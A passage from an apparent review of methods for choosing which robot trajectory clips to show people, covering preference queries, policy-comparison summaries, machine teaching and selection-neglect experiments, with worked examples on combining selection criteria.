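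One advantage of replaying the same plant was that nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant, perhaps because the replay made mistakes obvious at once. A teacher could watch one replay to check the demonstration, then watch the robot at a few new positions to see what it has learned.

The last group also watched five attempts after each demonstration, while the replay group watched one, so part of the benefit may come from seeing more attempts. Each attempt took about 25 seconds, so the last group spent roughly two minutes watching per demonstration. This group chose better demonstrations but left the most positions unlearned, possibly because the watching led them to run out of time or stop too early. Efficiency per demonstration therefore doesn't show which method makes the best use of a person's time.

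If a task is simple enough, one picture can show all the trajectories, and nobody has to select among them. In another experiment by Sena and Howard, 30 people taught a small arm to move through a flat maze. A single picture showed the path the robot would take from each of 140 starting points, with successful paths in green and failed ones in red. With this picture, median efficiency rose from 7.6% to 13.4%. The paths of a seven-jointed arm in a cluttered kitchen are harder to draw this way.

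### Clips too alike to compare

A query can fail because its two clips are nearly the same. In a test by Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) for *S-EPOA*, people's choices between clips of simulated robots matched the true reward less often when the two clips had closer rewards.

They also give an approximate proof that ensemble disagreement favours such pairs. Suppose the models' estimates of the difference in total reward between two clips are typically off by 1 in either direction. If the true difference is 0, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the estimates into probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If the true difference is 3, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.98. The same errors produce much more disagreement about clips of equal quality because the formula's curve is steepest where the difference is 0. However, the proof assumes that the models are equally inaccurate about all clips. In practice,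 the models may also disagree because a behaviour is unlike their training data, and a person may find such a clip easy to judge.

In S-EPOA, the robot first learns a repertoire of distinct behaviours without any reward. The program then scores pairs of clips taken from different behaviours:

score = (1 + predicted difference in reward) × (1 + disagreement)

Disagreement and predicted difference both run from 0 to 1. A pair with a disagreement of 0.8 and a predicted difference of 0.1 scores 1.98, and one with 0.6 for both scores 2.56, so the program picks the second pair, which should be easier to judge. Mu and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher who guesses whenever two trajectories earn nearly the same reward. On one running task, the teacher could judge 48% of the pairs chosen by S-EPOA and 33% of those chosen by disagreement. With a four-legged runner, the difference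 was smaller, at 29% and 25%. People also found the trajectories in S-EPOA's pairs easier to tell apart.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs by movement instead of reward. The program first keeps the 30% of candidate pairs in which the gripper moves around most, because a clip of a nearly motionless arm gives a person little to judge. For each clip, it then finds the line along which the gripper's positions are most spread out. It selects pairs whose lines point in different directions, preferring low values for the cosine of the angle between them. But a line has no inherent direction, so unless the program settles the sign in some other way, two clips showing movement along the same line can score −1 and be treated as opposites.

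The full system succeeded in 97% of trials on average across six simulated tasks, compared with 70% for the best competing method and 54% for the same learning method without the new components. On a real arm, the policy trained with SENIOR opened a box in 90% of 20 attempts, compared with 55% for the next best policy. Part of the gain comes from a second component, which steers the robot towards unfamiliar states that resemble behaviour people have preferred, but selection alone still beat the basic method.

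Ni and colleagues answered the queries with a program that compared true rewards. This program never confuses similar clips, so easier questions can't explain these gains. Clips with more movement may instead contain more information about the task. When the researchers made 10% of the answers wrong, performance dropped sharply, so human teachers might benefit even more if clearer pairs reduce their mistakes, but this is a guess until people have answered the queries. The rule would also suit an auditor badly. If the robot in trajectory H stood still with the mug for most of its minute, the rule would tend to discard the clips that show the failure.

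Very easy pairs also have a drawback. A simulated robot that is learning to walk mostly falls over at first. Kompatscher and colleagues warn that if people only say that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot will learn to stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward against lying still, to learn that moving forward matters. The researchers' interface shows the tree of similar clips and lets people pick two groups to compare, so they can cover the whole range from bad to good.

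On six tasks, a simulated user who did this achieved an average final reward 69% higher than one who answered ordinary queries, after rewards were rescaled to make the tasks comparable. But each comparison of two groups produces several labels. With equal numbers of labels, the advantage was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.08). The simulated user also chose groups by their true rewards, which a real person could only estimate by watching.

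### Clips that differ in too many ways

The clips in a pair can also differ too much. Suppose one clip shows a robot passing a person slowly, two metres away, in an empty room, and the other shows it passing quickly, half a metre away, in a crowded corridor. Most people would prefer the first, but their answer doesn't show whether they care about the distance, the speed or the crowd. A program can separate these reasons over many queries in which the features vary separately, but after five or ten queries, several explanations may still fit. Rules that maximise the difference between clips, like the one in *VARIQuery*, make such pairs more likely.

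De Heuvel and colleagues avoid the problem in *EnQuery* by generating the clips specially. Their simulated robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or a person. An ordinary policy without randomness would always take the same path through a given scene, so there would be nothing to compare. They therefore trained four policies together, with a term in the training objective that rewards them for choosing different actions:

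−κ × α × (sum of squared differences between one policy's action and the others')

Training minimises this quantity along with the usual objective. κ sets the strength of the effect, and α shrinks as the robot nears the goal, where detours are less useful. The four policies produce up to six pairs of paths per scene, all with the same start, goal, obstacles and person, so a viewer's preference within a pair must come from how the robot moved.

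Raising κ above about 0.07 to get more variety made the policies' success rate fall rapidly. The program also filters out paths that collide or cross themselves, so people can't reject them. With few queries, EnQuery matched the user's preferences better than randomly chosen four-second clips from different scenes did. The user was again simulated and always preferred the path that stayed farther from the person. Because this rule leaves no doubt about why a path is preferred, the test can't show how much the matched scenes would help a real user. Even in the same scene, two paths can differ in speed, length and clearance at once.

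Matched pairs are also useful to auditors. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes 625 simulated kitchen scenarios built from 18 obstacles, seven routes and five layouts. Within each combination of route and layout, only the obstacle changes, so a baby in one scenario may be replaced by a vase or a trash bin in the same place in another. A careful robot should pass the baby more slowly and at a greater distance than the bin. None of the kinds of policy tested did this consistently, even with explicit safety instructions.

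Bae and colleagues scored the robots automatically, but a person could watch the same pairs. A clip of a robot passing a baby without touching it may look acceptable by itself. If a second clip shows the robot passing a bin at the same speed and distance, the viewer can see that the baby made no difference. An ordinary pool will rarely contain such a match, so someone has to create it. For trajectory G, an engineer could replace the glass jug with a cardboard box and run the robot again from the same position. If the arm also passes the box at 4 cm, it probably isn't giving the jug extra room for being fragile.

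## Selecting contrasts and examples to teach the viewer

Some methods start with the conclusion a viewer should reach and select clips that lead to it, as an engineer would when pairing the glass jug with a cardboard box. They either find situations where two policies behave differently, or treat the viewer as a learner and select the examples that would teach that learner the robot's goals.

### Where two policies part ways

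Separate summaries are a poor way to compare two good robots. HIGHLIGHTS may pick the same important moments for both, and both robots may act sensibly in them. If the summaries show different situations instead, the viewer can't tell what either robot would have done in the other's situations. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) proposes DISAGREEMENTS, a method that puts both policies in the same situations and shows where their actions differ.

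1. One policy, the Leader, controls a simulated robot. At every step the program also computes what the other policy, the Disagreer, would do.
2. When the two actions differ, the program saves the state, lets the Disagreer take over for five or ten steps and records where it ends up.
3. It restores the saved state and the Leader carries on.
4. After ten runs the policies swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.
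5. The program ranks the disagreements and keeps the top five, leaving out clips that overlap too much or that start or end in the same state.

Many disagreements hardly matter. Two cars may overtake a lorry on different sides and be back in the same lane seconds later. The ranking therefore depends on where each policy has got to by the end of the split. Two policies may have learned their Q-values on different scales, so the program first rescales each policy's values to run from 0 to 1. The value V of a state is the sum of the two policies' rescaled values for it, and the importance of a disagreement is

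|V(Leader's last state) − V(Disagreer's last state)|

Suppose one household robot ends up beside the shelf, in a state that the two policies value at 0.9 and 0.8, while the other gets stuck behind a chair, in a state they value at 0.3 and 0.4. The importance is the difference between the two states' totals, 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. Now suppose a hasty robot and a cautious one each value their own last state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.2. Both states total 1.1, so the importance is zero. The formula finds cases where both policies' estimates imply that one of them did badly, but it can miss cases where the policies have different priorities, which may matter more to a buyer.

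Amitai and Amir tested the method on Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The three computer players averaged about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Seventy-four people recruited online saw either DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS clips and picked the better player of each pair. Those who saw DISAGREEMENTS were right significantly more often on all three pairs. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS struggled even when one player scored about twice as much as the other. Their comments suggest that a single clip of the best player hopping between logs made it look indecisive.

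Part of the gain may come from the format. DISAGREEMENTS shows both players on screen at once, so its viewers saw each player in ten clips instead of five.

A second experiment, with 45 people, used simulated cars trained to prioritize different things, such as distance from other vehicles or speed in the right-hand lane. Participants judged which car prioritized a given trait more. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better in only one of the two comparisons, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. One possible reason for the weaker result is that the formula does not detect conflicts between priorities. Participants' confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two methods in either experiment.

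On a real arm, two policies will differ at least slightly at every step, so an engineer would have to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. The method also doesn't show behavior the policies share, such as both robots passing 4 cm from the jug.

### Judging whether an update helped

People who correct a robot have to make the same kind of comparison when they get a new version of it. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) recruited 308 people online to train an agent in a gridworld, of whom 280 remained after exclusions. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every move.

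In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The program then searched a small bank of pre-trained policies and picked the one that agreed best with all their corrections so far. What participants saw next depended on their group.

| Group | Participants | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 69 | A notice of the update |
| Same context | 62 | Both versions on the board they had just corrected |
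| Random context | 76 | Both versions on a board drawn at random from 18 |
| Salient contrast | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

The first group saw no demonstration, and the program adopted every update for them. The other groups chose which version to keep. In the first group, 74% of the updates improved the score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved the average over all 18 boards. Some updates evidently fixed the problem a participant had pointed out but lowered the score on other boards.

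People who saw the same context were the best at judging whether the update had helped on that board. However, people who saw the salient contrast were significantly more likely than any other group to choose the version that performed better on average over all 18 boards. The gap was widest when the update had not improved the agent. In those cases, people were correct 72.7% of the time with the salient contrast and 42.0% with the same context. Guessing would have given 50%, so people who saw the same context were too ready to accept a bad update, even though the instructions had warned that updates can do harm. If 35 of every 100 updates fail to help, people would accept about 20 of those 35 with the same context and about 10 with the salient contrast.

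Satisfaction ratings did not reflect this. They averaged 4.98 for the same context, 4.90 for the salient contrast and 4.61 for the random context, with no significant differences. People rated the same context significantly higher when asked whether the clips helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent. A designer who relied on ratings would probably have chosen the same context, which let more bad updates through.

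At the end, participants decided whether they or their agent would play a round for a bonus. Those who saw the salient contrast chose the agent most often, though the difference was clearly significant only against the random context. Only in the salient-contrast group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who didn't, which suggests that they knew when to rely on it. Agents in this group averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 with the random context and 8.11 with no demonstration. The last comparison is not quite fair, because people without a demonstration had no chance to reject an update.

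The biggest obstacle to using this method on a real robot is that the program used the true scoring rule, which also defined the right answer, to choose the contrast. People usually can't write such a rule for a household robot. If they could, a program could score both versions and reject the worse one without asking a human. In practice, the program would have to choose the contrast using an estimate, such as a reward model or the policies' own Q-values, and Solomon and colleagues did not test how well that works.

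Even with a perfect rule, showing the largest difference can mislead the viewer. Suppose a new version scores 1 point better on 17 of 18 boards and 6 points worse on the last. It is 0.6 points better on average, but the largest difference is on the board where it does worse. A viewer who sees only that board will probably reject a good update.

### Picking examples for a learner

Someone who understands what a robot is trying to achieve can predict it in situations that no clip has shown. *Machine teaching* is the study of how to choose the smallest set of examples from which a given learner will grasp a concept. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, apply it to robots' goals. They write the robot's reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars:

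R = θ · φ

Here φ is the list of features and θ the list of weights. The viewer is assumed to know the features but not the weights, and to start with some belief P(θ) about them. After watching trajectories ξ₁ to ξₙ, the viewer's belief follows from Bayes' rule:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

Roboticists call this kind of inference *inverse reinforcement learning* and normally use it to let robots work out what people want. Here the viewer makes the inference. The program computes what the robot would do in many situations and selects the example that most increases the viewer's predicted belief in the true weights, θ*. It repeats this until no further example helps or it has chosen ten.

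What the viewer learns from a trajectory ξ depends on P(ξ | θ), which describes how the viewer judges whether ξ fits a set of weights θ. In the exact version, it is 1 if ξ is the best possible trajectory for θ and 0 otherwise, so a single trajectory can rule out every wrong set of weights. Real people can't calculate so precisely, so the approximate versions use the distance d between the trajectory shown and the best trajectory for θ. A threshold version keeps θ if d is at most a limit τ. A gradual version multiplies the belief in θ by e^(−λd), so a poor fit makes θ less likely but never rules it out.

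As an invented example, suppose the household robot may be hasty, balanced or timid, and the viewer thinks each is equally likely. The robot is in fact balanced. Its path past the jug differs on average by 5 cm from a hasty robot's path and by 20 cm from a timid robot's. The table shows the viewer's belief after one clip, with τ = 10 cm and λ = 0.1 per centimetre.

| Assumed viewer | Hasty | Balanced | Timid |
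|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gradual | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.08 |

An exact viewer needs no more clips after this one. For the other two viewers, the program would look for a situation in which a hasty robot behaves very differently from a balanced one. A clip from an empty room would leave every belief at one third, because all three robots would take the same path.

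Huang and colleagues measured d in three ways: as lost reward, as the physical distance between the paths, and as whether the two trajectories followed the same broad strategy. They tested the resulting selections with a simulated car on a three-lane motorway, where varying another vehicle's position and speed gave 21,216 situations. In the informative situations, the car had two main options, such as speeding up to merge in front of the other vehicle or slowing down to merge behind it. After watching the selected examples, participants saw four possible trajectories in each of six new situations and picked the one that matched the car's style. The score for each answer was the participant's confidence rating, counted as negative if the answer was wrong.

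The exact version selected only one example. Among the 161 participants left after exclusions, the threshold version with physical distance did best and significantly beat the exact version (p = 0.025). But the researchers made this comparison after picking the best of five approximate versions, which makes a low p-value more likely by chance. Most of the other approximate versions did little better than the exact version. The number of examples made almost no difference.

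A further 28 people watched eight randomly drawn situations. The best version did better than these random examples, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). This seems to be because the model of the viewer leaves out one kind of mistake. People who had seen the car take one of two options, but never the other, tended to assume that it always took that option. They did worse on the option they hadn't seen than people who had seen neither.

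The researchers then added examples until every option had appeared at least once. After this change, the selected examples did beat random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Random examples with the same variety were not significantly better than purely random ones (p = 0.159). This is weak evidence that modelling the viewer helps. The evidence that one-sided selections mislead viewers is more convincing, particularly since Frost and colleagues saw people overgeneralise in much the same way from clips in which a robot always started in the same room.

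### Viewers who copy and viewers who infer

A viewer can predict a robot's action by inferring its goals, or by remembering the most similar situation and expecting the same action. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues compared summaries designed for these two ways of reasoning in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019). For a viewer who compares situations, the program picks single states so that as many of the remaining states as possible resemble a shown state in which the robot takes the same action. For a viewer who infers goals, it picks short trajectories that together rule out as many wrong goals as possible.

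Simulated learners predicted actions much more accurately when the summary suited them. On the test questions for a small gridworld, they got 78% to 100% of actions right from the summary designed for them and 11% to 22% from the other one.

Lage and colleagues then asked 147 people to predict nine actions each, either in the gridworld or in a simulation of HIV treatment with disguised names. In the HIV simulation, the policy chose drugs based on six measurements.

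| Task | Summary for copying | Summary for inferring goals | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% |
| Gridworld | 38% | 37% | 20% |

In the medical task, 78% of participants described copying and only one described inferring goals. The summary designed for copying helped them significantly. It also had an advantage unrelated to reasoning, because its twelve separate states can cover more kinds of situation than four sequences of three states.

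In the gridworld, the choice of summary made no difference, perhaps because people's approaches varied. About 27% described inferring goals and 15% described copying, while the other answers were too vague to classify. The 20 people who clearly inferred goals got 66% right, and the 11 who copied got 27%. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may copy when a task is unfamiliar. An owner probably understands what a mug-carrying robot is for, but may not understand the purpose of a machine that sorts chemical samples.

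Some participants also reasoned about things the model left out. The gridworld instructions said that the agent responded only to tile colours, yet several people concluded that it was heading for the centre of the screen.

### Testing the viewer along the way

How much an example teaches depends on what the viewer expected to see. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that standard methods compare the robot's path with alternatives in which it makes one odd move and then behaves perfectly, which can seem nonsensical to people. The paper instead generates alternatives from goals the viewer might attribute to the robot.

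Suppose a delivery robot's planner gives crossing a patch of mud three times the penalty of an ordinary step. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid the mud, the viewer learns that the penalty for mud is at least that of two steps. If it later drives through mud rather than take four extra steps, the viewer learns that the penalty is at most that of four. The second clip teaches a lot to a viewer who thought the robot would always avoid mud, but nothing to one who already expected it to drive through.

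A sequence of clips planned in advance can't adapt when a viewer misses a lesson. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) report in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* that a planned sequence in earlier work improved people's understanding of the later lessons but worsened their understanding of the early ones, perhaps because it moved on too fast. They therefore test the viewer between lessons.

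The program uses a *particle filter*, a large collection of guesses about what the viewer believes, each of them a possible set of weights. After a demonstration, it downgrades the guesses that don't fit, and downgrades them more the worse they fit. When the viewer predicts a path wrongly in a test, the program favors guesses that would explain the mistake. It then shows the correct path and a new demonstration aimed at the misunderstanding, and tests the viewer again until the answer is right.

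The study had three groups of 68 people, who learned to predict two gridworld robots. One group saw only planned demonstrations, one also took tests and saw the correct answers, and one got the full treatment. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. Lee and colleagues measured *regret*, the reward lost if the robot followed the participant's predicted path instead of its own. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and answers, and 0.24 with the full treatment. Only the 43% reduction from demonstrations alone to the full treatment was significant, and it came mainly from the harder robot.

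Some of the improvement may come from practice, since the final exam used the same kind of question as the tests. The groups did not differ significantly in how well people thought they understood the robot. On the harder robot, people who took tests without further demonstrations found the system less usable than people who took no tests, and several said they wanted more demonstrations to clear up their confusion.

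### Showing what the robot would not do

Mathematics teachers sometimes give pupils a wrong solution and ask what is wrong with it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* applies this method to teaching people a robot's policy. An erroneous example must show a path the robot would not take, so it cannot come from the pool of recordings. The wrong paths came instead from earlier participants' test answers. For each question, the study used the most common mistake or, if no single path dominated, one that reflected the most common misconception.

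All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and took tests on the same situations. Fourteen only predicted the robot's path. Thirteen also explained their reasoning in writing. Twelve saw a wrong path, explained the error, and then gave and explained the right one.

Neither addition had a significant effect on an immediate exam or a second one 24 to 36 hours later. Between the two exams, average scores rose slightly among people who had written explanations, with or without wrong paths, and fell slightly among the rest. The study presents this as better retention, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct paths and 0.23 for regret). Only 30 people came back for the second exam, including eight of the thirteen who had explained their own predictions. The study estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people per group.

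The written explanations give some support to methods that assume viewers infer goals. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly reasoned about the penalties and rewards of different squares, and two mostly copied earlier demonstrations. Those who reasoned about penalties and rewards generally did best. A gridworld where every coloured square has a fixed value probably encourages this, so fewer viewers may reason this way about a robot in a kitchen.

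### Queries that reveal what the robot has learned

To avoid misleading queries, like the one that made the dish-stacking robot look confused about stacking, Habibian and colleagues use a formula for how people read a query. They summarise what the robot has learned as a list z, which holds the average of each feature in the behaviour the robot would now produce and its spread. The person is assumed to expect queries that look like that behaviour:

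P(query | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here μ and σ are the average and spread of the features in the clips on the screen. Suppose the robot is sure that stacking error should be 0, while its preferred carrying height averages 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. If both motions in a query stack the dishes, one at height 0.2 and the other at 0.8, the query matches z exactly and scores 1. If one motion stacks the dishes at height 0, and the other carries them at height 1 and misses the stack by 1, the score is e^(−0.54), or about 0.58. After three queries like this, the combined score is 0.2, so the person has good reason to believe the robot has learned something else.

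The program chooses the query that maximises

information gain + λ × the person's belief in the correct z

With λ = 0, the robot chooses queries only for what it can learn from them. As it learns, there is less information left to gain, so its queries gradually begin to show what it knows. This timing is useful because the teacher needs to know near the end whether to stop. In simulations, people's beliefs improved when they considered the last three queries, but not when they considered only the most recent one.

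In an online survey, 50 people watched sets of three queries chosen to be revealing and worked out which of three preferences the robot was still unsure about. It made no significant difference whether each query dealt with all the preferences or only one.

Ten people then taught a real arm, and found the queries that balanced both aims significantly easier to answer and more revealing than queries chosen only for information. In a later test, the researchers secretly prevented the arm from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve queries chosen only for information, participants were undecided about whether the arm had learned each preference, including the ones it had learned. Someone this unsure might keep teaching the robot things it already knows, or deploy it without realising what it hasn't learned.

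### When the model of the viewer is wrong

Tests can correct a program's estimate of what the viewer believes, but only among the beliefs that the program can represent. If its features are tile colours, no set of weights can represent "the robot likes the centre of the screen". In the household, a viewer may think that the robot slows down because somebody is watching. A program whose only features are speed and clearance would treat this as a belief about caution and choose clips that don't address it. A simple way to discover such beliefs is to ask people to explain their predictions in words, as in the study of erroneous examples.

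The right answer can also be missing from the program's list of possible goals. In *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein criticise earlier methods for requiring the true goal to be on a fixed list, and for slowing down as the list grows. Their own method allows a continuous range of rewards and scores each action by

P(action | true reward) / average P(action | rewards the viewer may believe in)

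A detour that the robot takes 90% of the time scores 3 if the viewer's beliefs imply 30%, and 1 if the viewer expects 90%. The method therefore favours behaviour that will surprise this viewer, but it still relies on people updating their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

When we don't know how a viewer reasons, examples that would work for several kinds of viewer are a safer choice. Huang and colleagues tested every selection on every type of simulated viewer. Examples chosen by physical distance worked well even when the program had assumed the wrong type of viewer, and they also worked best with real people.

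Machine teaching also assumes that the robot has explicit goals and that the examples show the best possible way to achieve them. Trajectory H doesn't fit, because the robot ran out of time with the mug still in its gripper. A viewer who infers goals would look for a reason why the robot wanted to stand there. A robot trained to copy demonstrations may have no explicit goals to teach.

The weights θ* usually come from the people who built the robot. If those weights imply that the robot keeps well away from fragile objects, trajectory G is evidence against them. A program that selects recordings to strengthen the viewer's belief in θ* would then leave G out, and the viewer would come away with a clear but mistaken idea of the robot. An auditor could instead use the same formula to find the recordings that θ* explains worst and review those first. In this example, G would be near the top of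 the list. None of these studies tested that use.

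## Combining criteria without misleading the viewer

Any rule that favors some trajectories over others changes the proportions the viewer sees. In the invented pool, one trajectory in eight is a failure. The three trajectories with the highest disagreement scores (F, E and H) include one failure, and so do the three with the lowest clearances (G, H and F). A viewer who took either set as typical would put the failure rate at 33% instead of 12.5%. The set chosen by disagreement also makes the robot look slow, because its rollouts last 43 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for the whole pool.

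Unlike the errors of random samples, these distortions don't average out, so the viewer has to correct for them.

### Judging by what is on the screen

Experiments outside robotics suggest that people often treat selected examples as if they were typical, a habit called *selection neglect*. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* reports that investment companies mostly advertise their better funds, and that both novice investors and financial professionals did not correct for this selection unless the advertisement made it obvious.

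A general warning may not be enough. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, showed people five companies worth over a billion dollars, each of which had both a founder who had graduated from college and one who had dropped out. One group saw only the graduates, and another saw only the dropouts. Participants had to acknowledge that there were plenty of counterexamples, then bet on whether a graduate's or a dropout's company was more likely to reach that value. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than those who had seen graduates.

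Knowing the exact selection rule can help a great deal. In *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) gave each of 186 students a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls, showed the student every red one but only about a tenth of the blue ones, and asked how many red balls the urn held. Under this rule, students would see slightly more red balls than blue on average even if the urn held only 10 red balls.

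A third of the urns should have held 60 red balls. Students who knew the exact rule for hiding draws gave that answer 31.3% of the time. Those who knew only that some draws were hidden gave it 53.1% of the time, only slightly closer to a third than the 56.6% among those who knew nothing about hidden draws. All three groups were about equally confident, and a background in statistics made no difference.

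Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found selection neglect even among people who had passed a quiz on the exact rule that decided which numbers they saw. They estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the side they had guessed, and added some from the other side only if there were fewer than three of these.

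In one task, people who guessed high saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average was (520 + 140) / 6 = 110. The average of the visible numbers alone was 130. Participants' mean answer was 119, compared with 110 in a group that saw a 70 on the screen for each missing number.

These averages mostly combine people who corrected fully for the missing numbers with people who ignored them completely. Together, these two groups made up 87% of the participants who used a consistent method. Feedback on earlier answers did not help. Harder arithmetic increased neglect, even when the missing numbers were just as easy to infer. A reminder on the answer screen to think about the unseen numbers reduced neglect by about half. The amount of calculation may also explain why knowing the exact rule was enough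 in the urn experiment, where students only had to choose among three answers.

### Evidence from robots

Nobody appears to have tested whether disclosing the selection rule helps people who watch recordings of robots or automated vehicles. The gridworld and driving studies in which people overgeneralised from one-sided clips didn't vary what viewers knew about the selection rule.

The most closely related experiment shows how much a single clip can matter. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 326 people watch three videos of a robot arm tasked with putting a plastic bottle in the trash. The first video was randomly assigned from a set of eleven, and the other two always showed successes. Before each video, participants bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss. The researchers combined the bet and the participant's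 confidence into a score from −5 to 5.

The score fell by 3.4 points on average after a video in which the robot pushed the bottle around without grasping it, and rose by 1.3 after a plain success. It hardly changed when the robot threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, an error that 42% of viewers mistook for a success. The evidence that the kind of failure mattered was weak after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, but it suggests that two selections with the same number of failures can leave different impressions.

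After the two further successes, 95% of participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. That bet is reasonable for anyone who thinks the robot succeeds more than half the time, so it doesn't show that participants misjudged the robot. People whose first video ended in failure averaged 3.9 on the scale, compared with 4.6 for the rest. Ending a short selection with successes may therefore undo much of the effect of an early failure.

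### What to tell the viewer

"Selected highlights" is the kind of vague caption that did little good in the urn experiment. An exact rule is better, but only if the viewer can use it to correct for how the recordings were chosen. The students could correct for selection because they were told how a ball's colour affected its chance of appearing. The caption "the three recordings on which the models disagreed most" doesn't allow this, because the viewer doesn't know how often high disagreement goes with failure.

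A caption that also gives the result is safer: "The robot succeeded in seven of eight attempts. These are the three on which the models disagreed most." The caption should probably stay visible while the viewer makes a judgement, as the reminder did in Enke's experiment. If nobody has recorded the outcome of every rollout, the success rate can be estimated from a separate random sample.

In the household-task study by Sheidlower and colleagues, participants were more comfortable with a robot when its stated success rate was higher. But when they were most confident that a robot would succeed, its stated rate averaged only about 76%, so some may have read a good rate as near certainty. The videos were a fair sample, so we can't tell from this study whether stating the success rate would offset a skewed selection of videos.

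### Filters, weighted scores and quotas

If the selection leaves out trajectory G, no caption can show the near miss. Combining criteria can add G to the selection, but the result depends on details that are easy to overlook.

A program can *filter* the pool by one score and then choose a varied set from what remains. Suppose it keeps the four trajectories with the highest disagreement scores, F, E, H and D. It then applies farthest-first selection to time and clearance, starting from F. It adds H and then picks D, an uneventful success, over E, which is almost identical to F. G ranks fifth by disagreement, so the filter discards it before the program considers variety. If the filter keeps five trajectories, the program picks F, G and H. An engineer could not tell from the disagreement scores that keeping five is better than keeping four.

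A *weighted score* combines several measurements into one number. For example, a program could subtract clearance from disagreement, so that uncertain runs and close passes both score highly. The table shows which runs the program would select with equal weights.

| How the program expresses the two measurements | Trajectories selected |
|---|---|
| Clearance in centimetres | G, H, F |
| Clearance in metres | F, G, E |
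| Both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | F, E, G |
| Both replaced by ranks | F, H, then a tie between E and G |

With clearance in centimetres, it varies by 38 across the pool while disagreement varies by only 0.29, so disagreement has no effect on the selection. Measuring clearance in metres instead replaces H, the failure, with E. Rescaling solves the same problem for distances, but here it still narrowly leaves H out. With each measurement rescaled from 0 for its least interesting value to 1 for its most interesting, F scores 1.37, E 1.21, G 1.10 and H 1.07.

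Rescaling also makes every score depend on the rest of the pool. Suppose a broken camera produces a ninth trajectory with a disagreement score of 1 and a clearance of 42 cm. E's rescaled disagreement falls from 0.90 to 0.27, and the order of the original four becomes G, F, H, E, even though those four rollouts haven't changed. Using ranks instead avoids this, but G's clearance of 4 cm then counts as only one place better than H's 25 cm.

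Whatever the scale, the weights determine how many centimetres of clearance count as much as one unit of disagreement, and there is rarely a good basis for choosing that number. Hoque and colleagues avoid this problem in their alarm by giving novelty and risk separate thresholds.

A *quota* also avoids it by reserving places for each criterion. To choose three trajectories, the program could draw one at random from all eight, then add the one with the lowest clearance among the remaining seven, then the one with the highest disagreement among the remaining six.

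| Random draw | Lowest clearance | Highest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E or H | G | F |
| G | H | F |
| F | G | E |

The near miss always appears, whatever the units. But the failure appears only if the random draw is H or G, which happens 25% of the time. Otherwise, the viewer sees three successes and may conclude that the robot never fails. Selecting by clearance alone would always include H. If the program has the outcome data, it can reserve a place for a failure. If it doesn't, the success rate in the caption matters even more.

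The random draw has to come first. If it came last, G and F would already have places and could not be drawn, so the draw would not be a fair sample of the pool. One random clip is almost useless for estimating the failure rate, but an engineer with thirty places to fill could reserve ten for random clips and estimate the rate from those. (Inverse-probability weighting can use other clips too, if the program selected them with known probabilities.) The interface can also label each clip with the reason for its selection, such as "chosen at random" or "closest pass", so that viewers know which clips to treat as typical.

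### Choosing ten queries from half a million

Researchers have most fully developed the approach of filtering and then diversifying for preference queries, where near-duplicate queries waste the teacher's answers. The method is called *batch active learning* because the program selects several queries at once instead of recalculating after every answer. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) proposed several fast approximations for robots. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) added a version based on determinantal point processes and compared them all.

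1. The program generates 500,000 pairs of trajectories from random actions.
2. It draws 1,000 possible reward functions that fit the person's answers so far.
3. It uses them to calculate the information gain of every pair and keeps the best 200.
4. It chooses ten varied pairs from the 200.
5. The person answers all ten, and the program returns to step 2.

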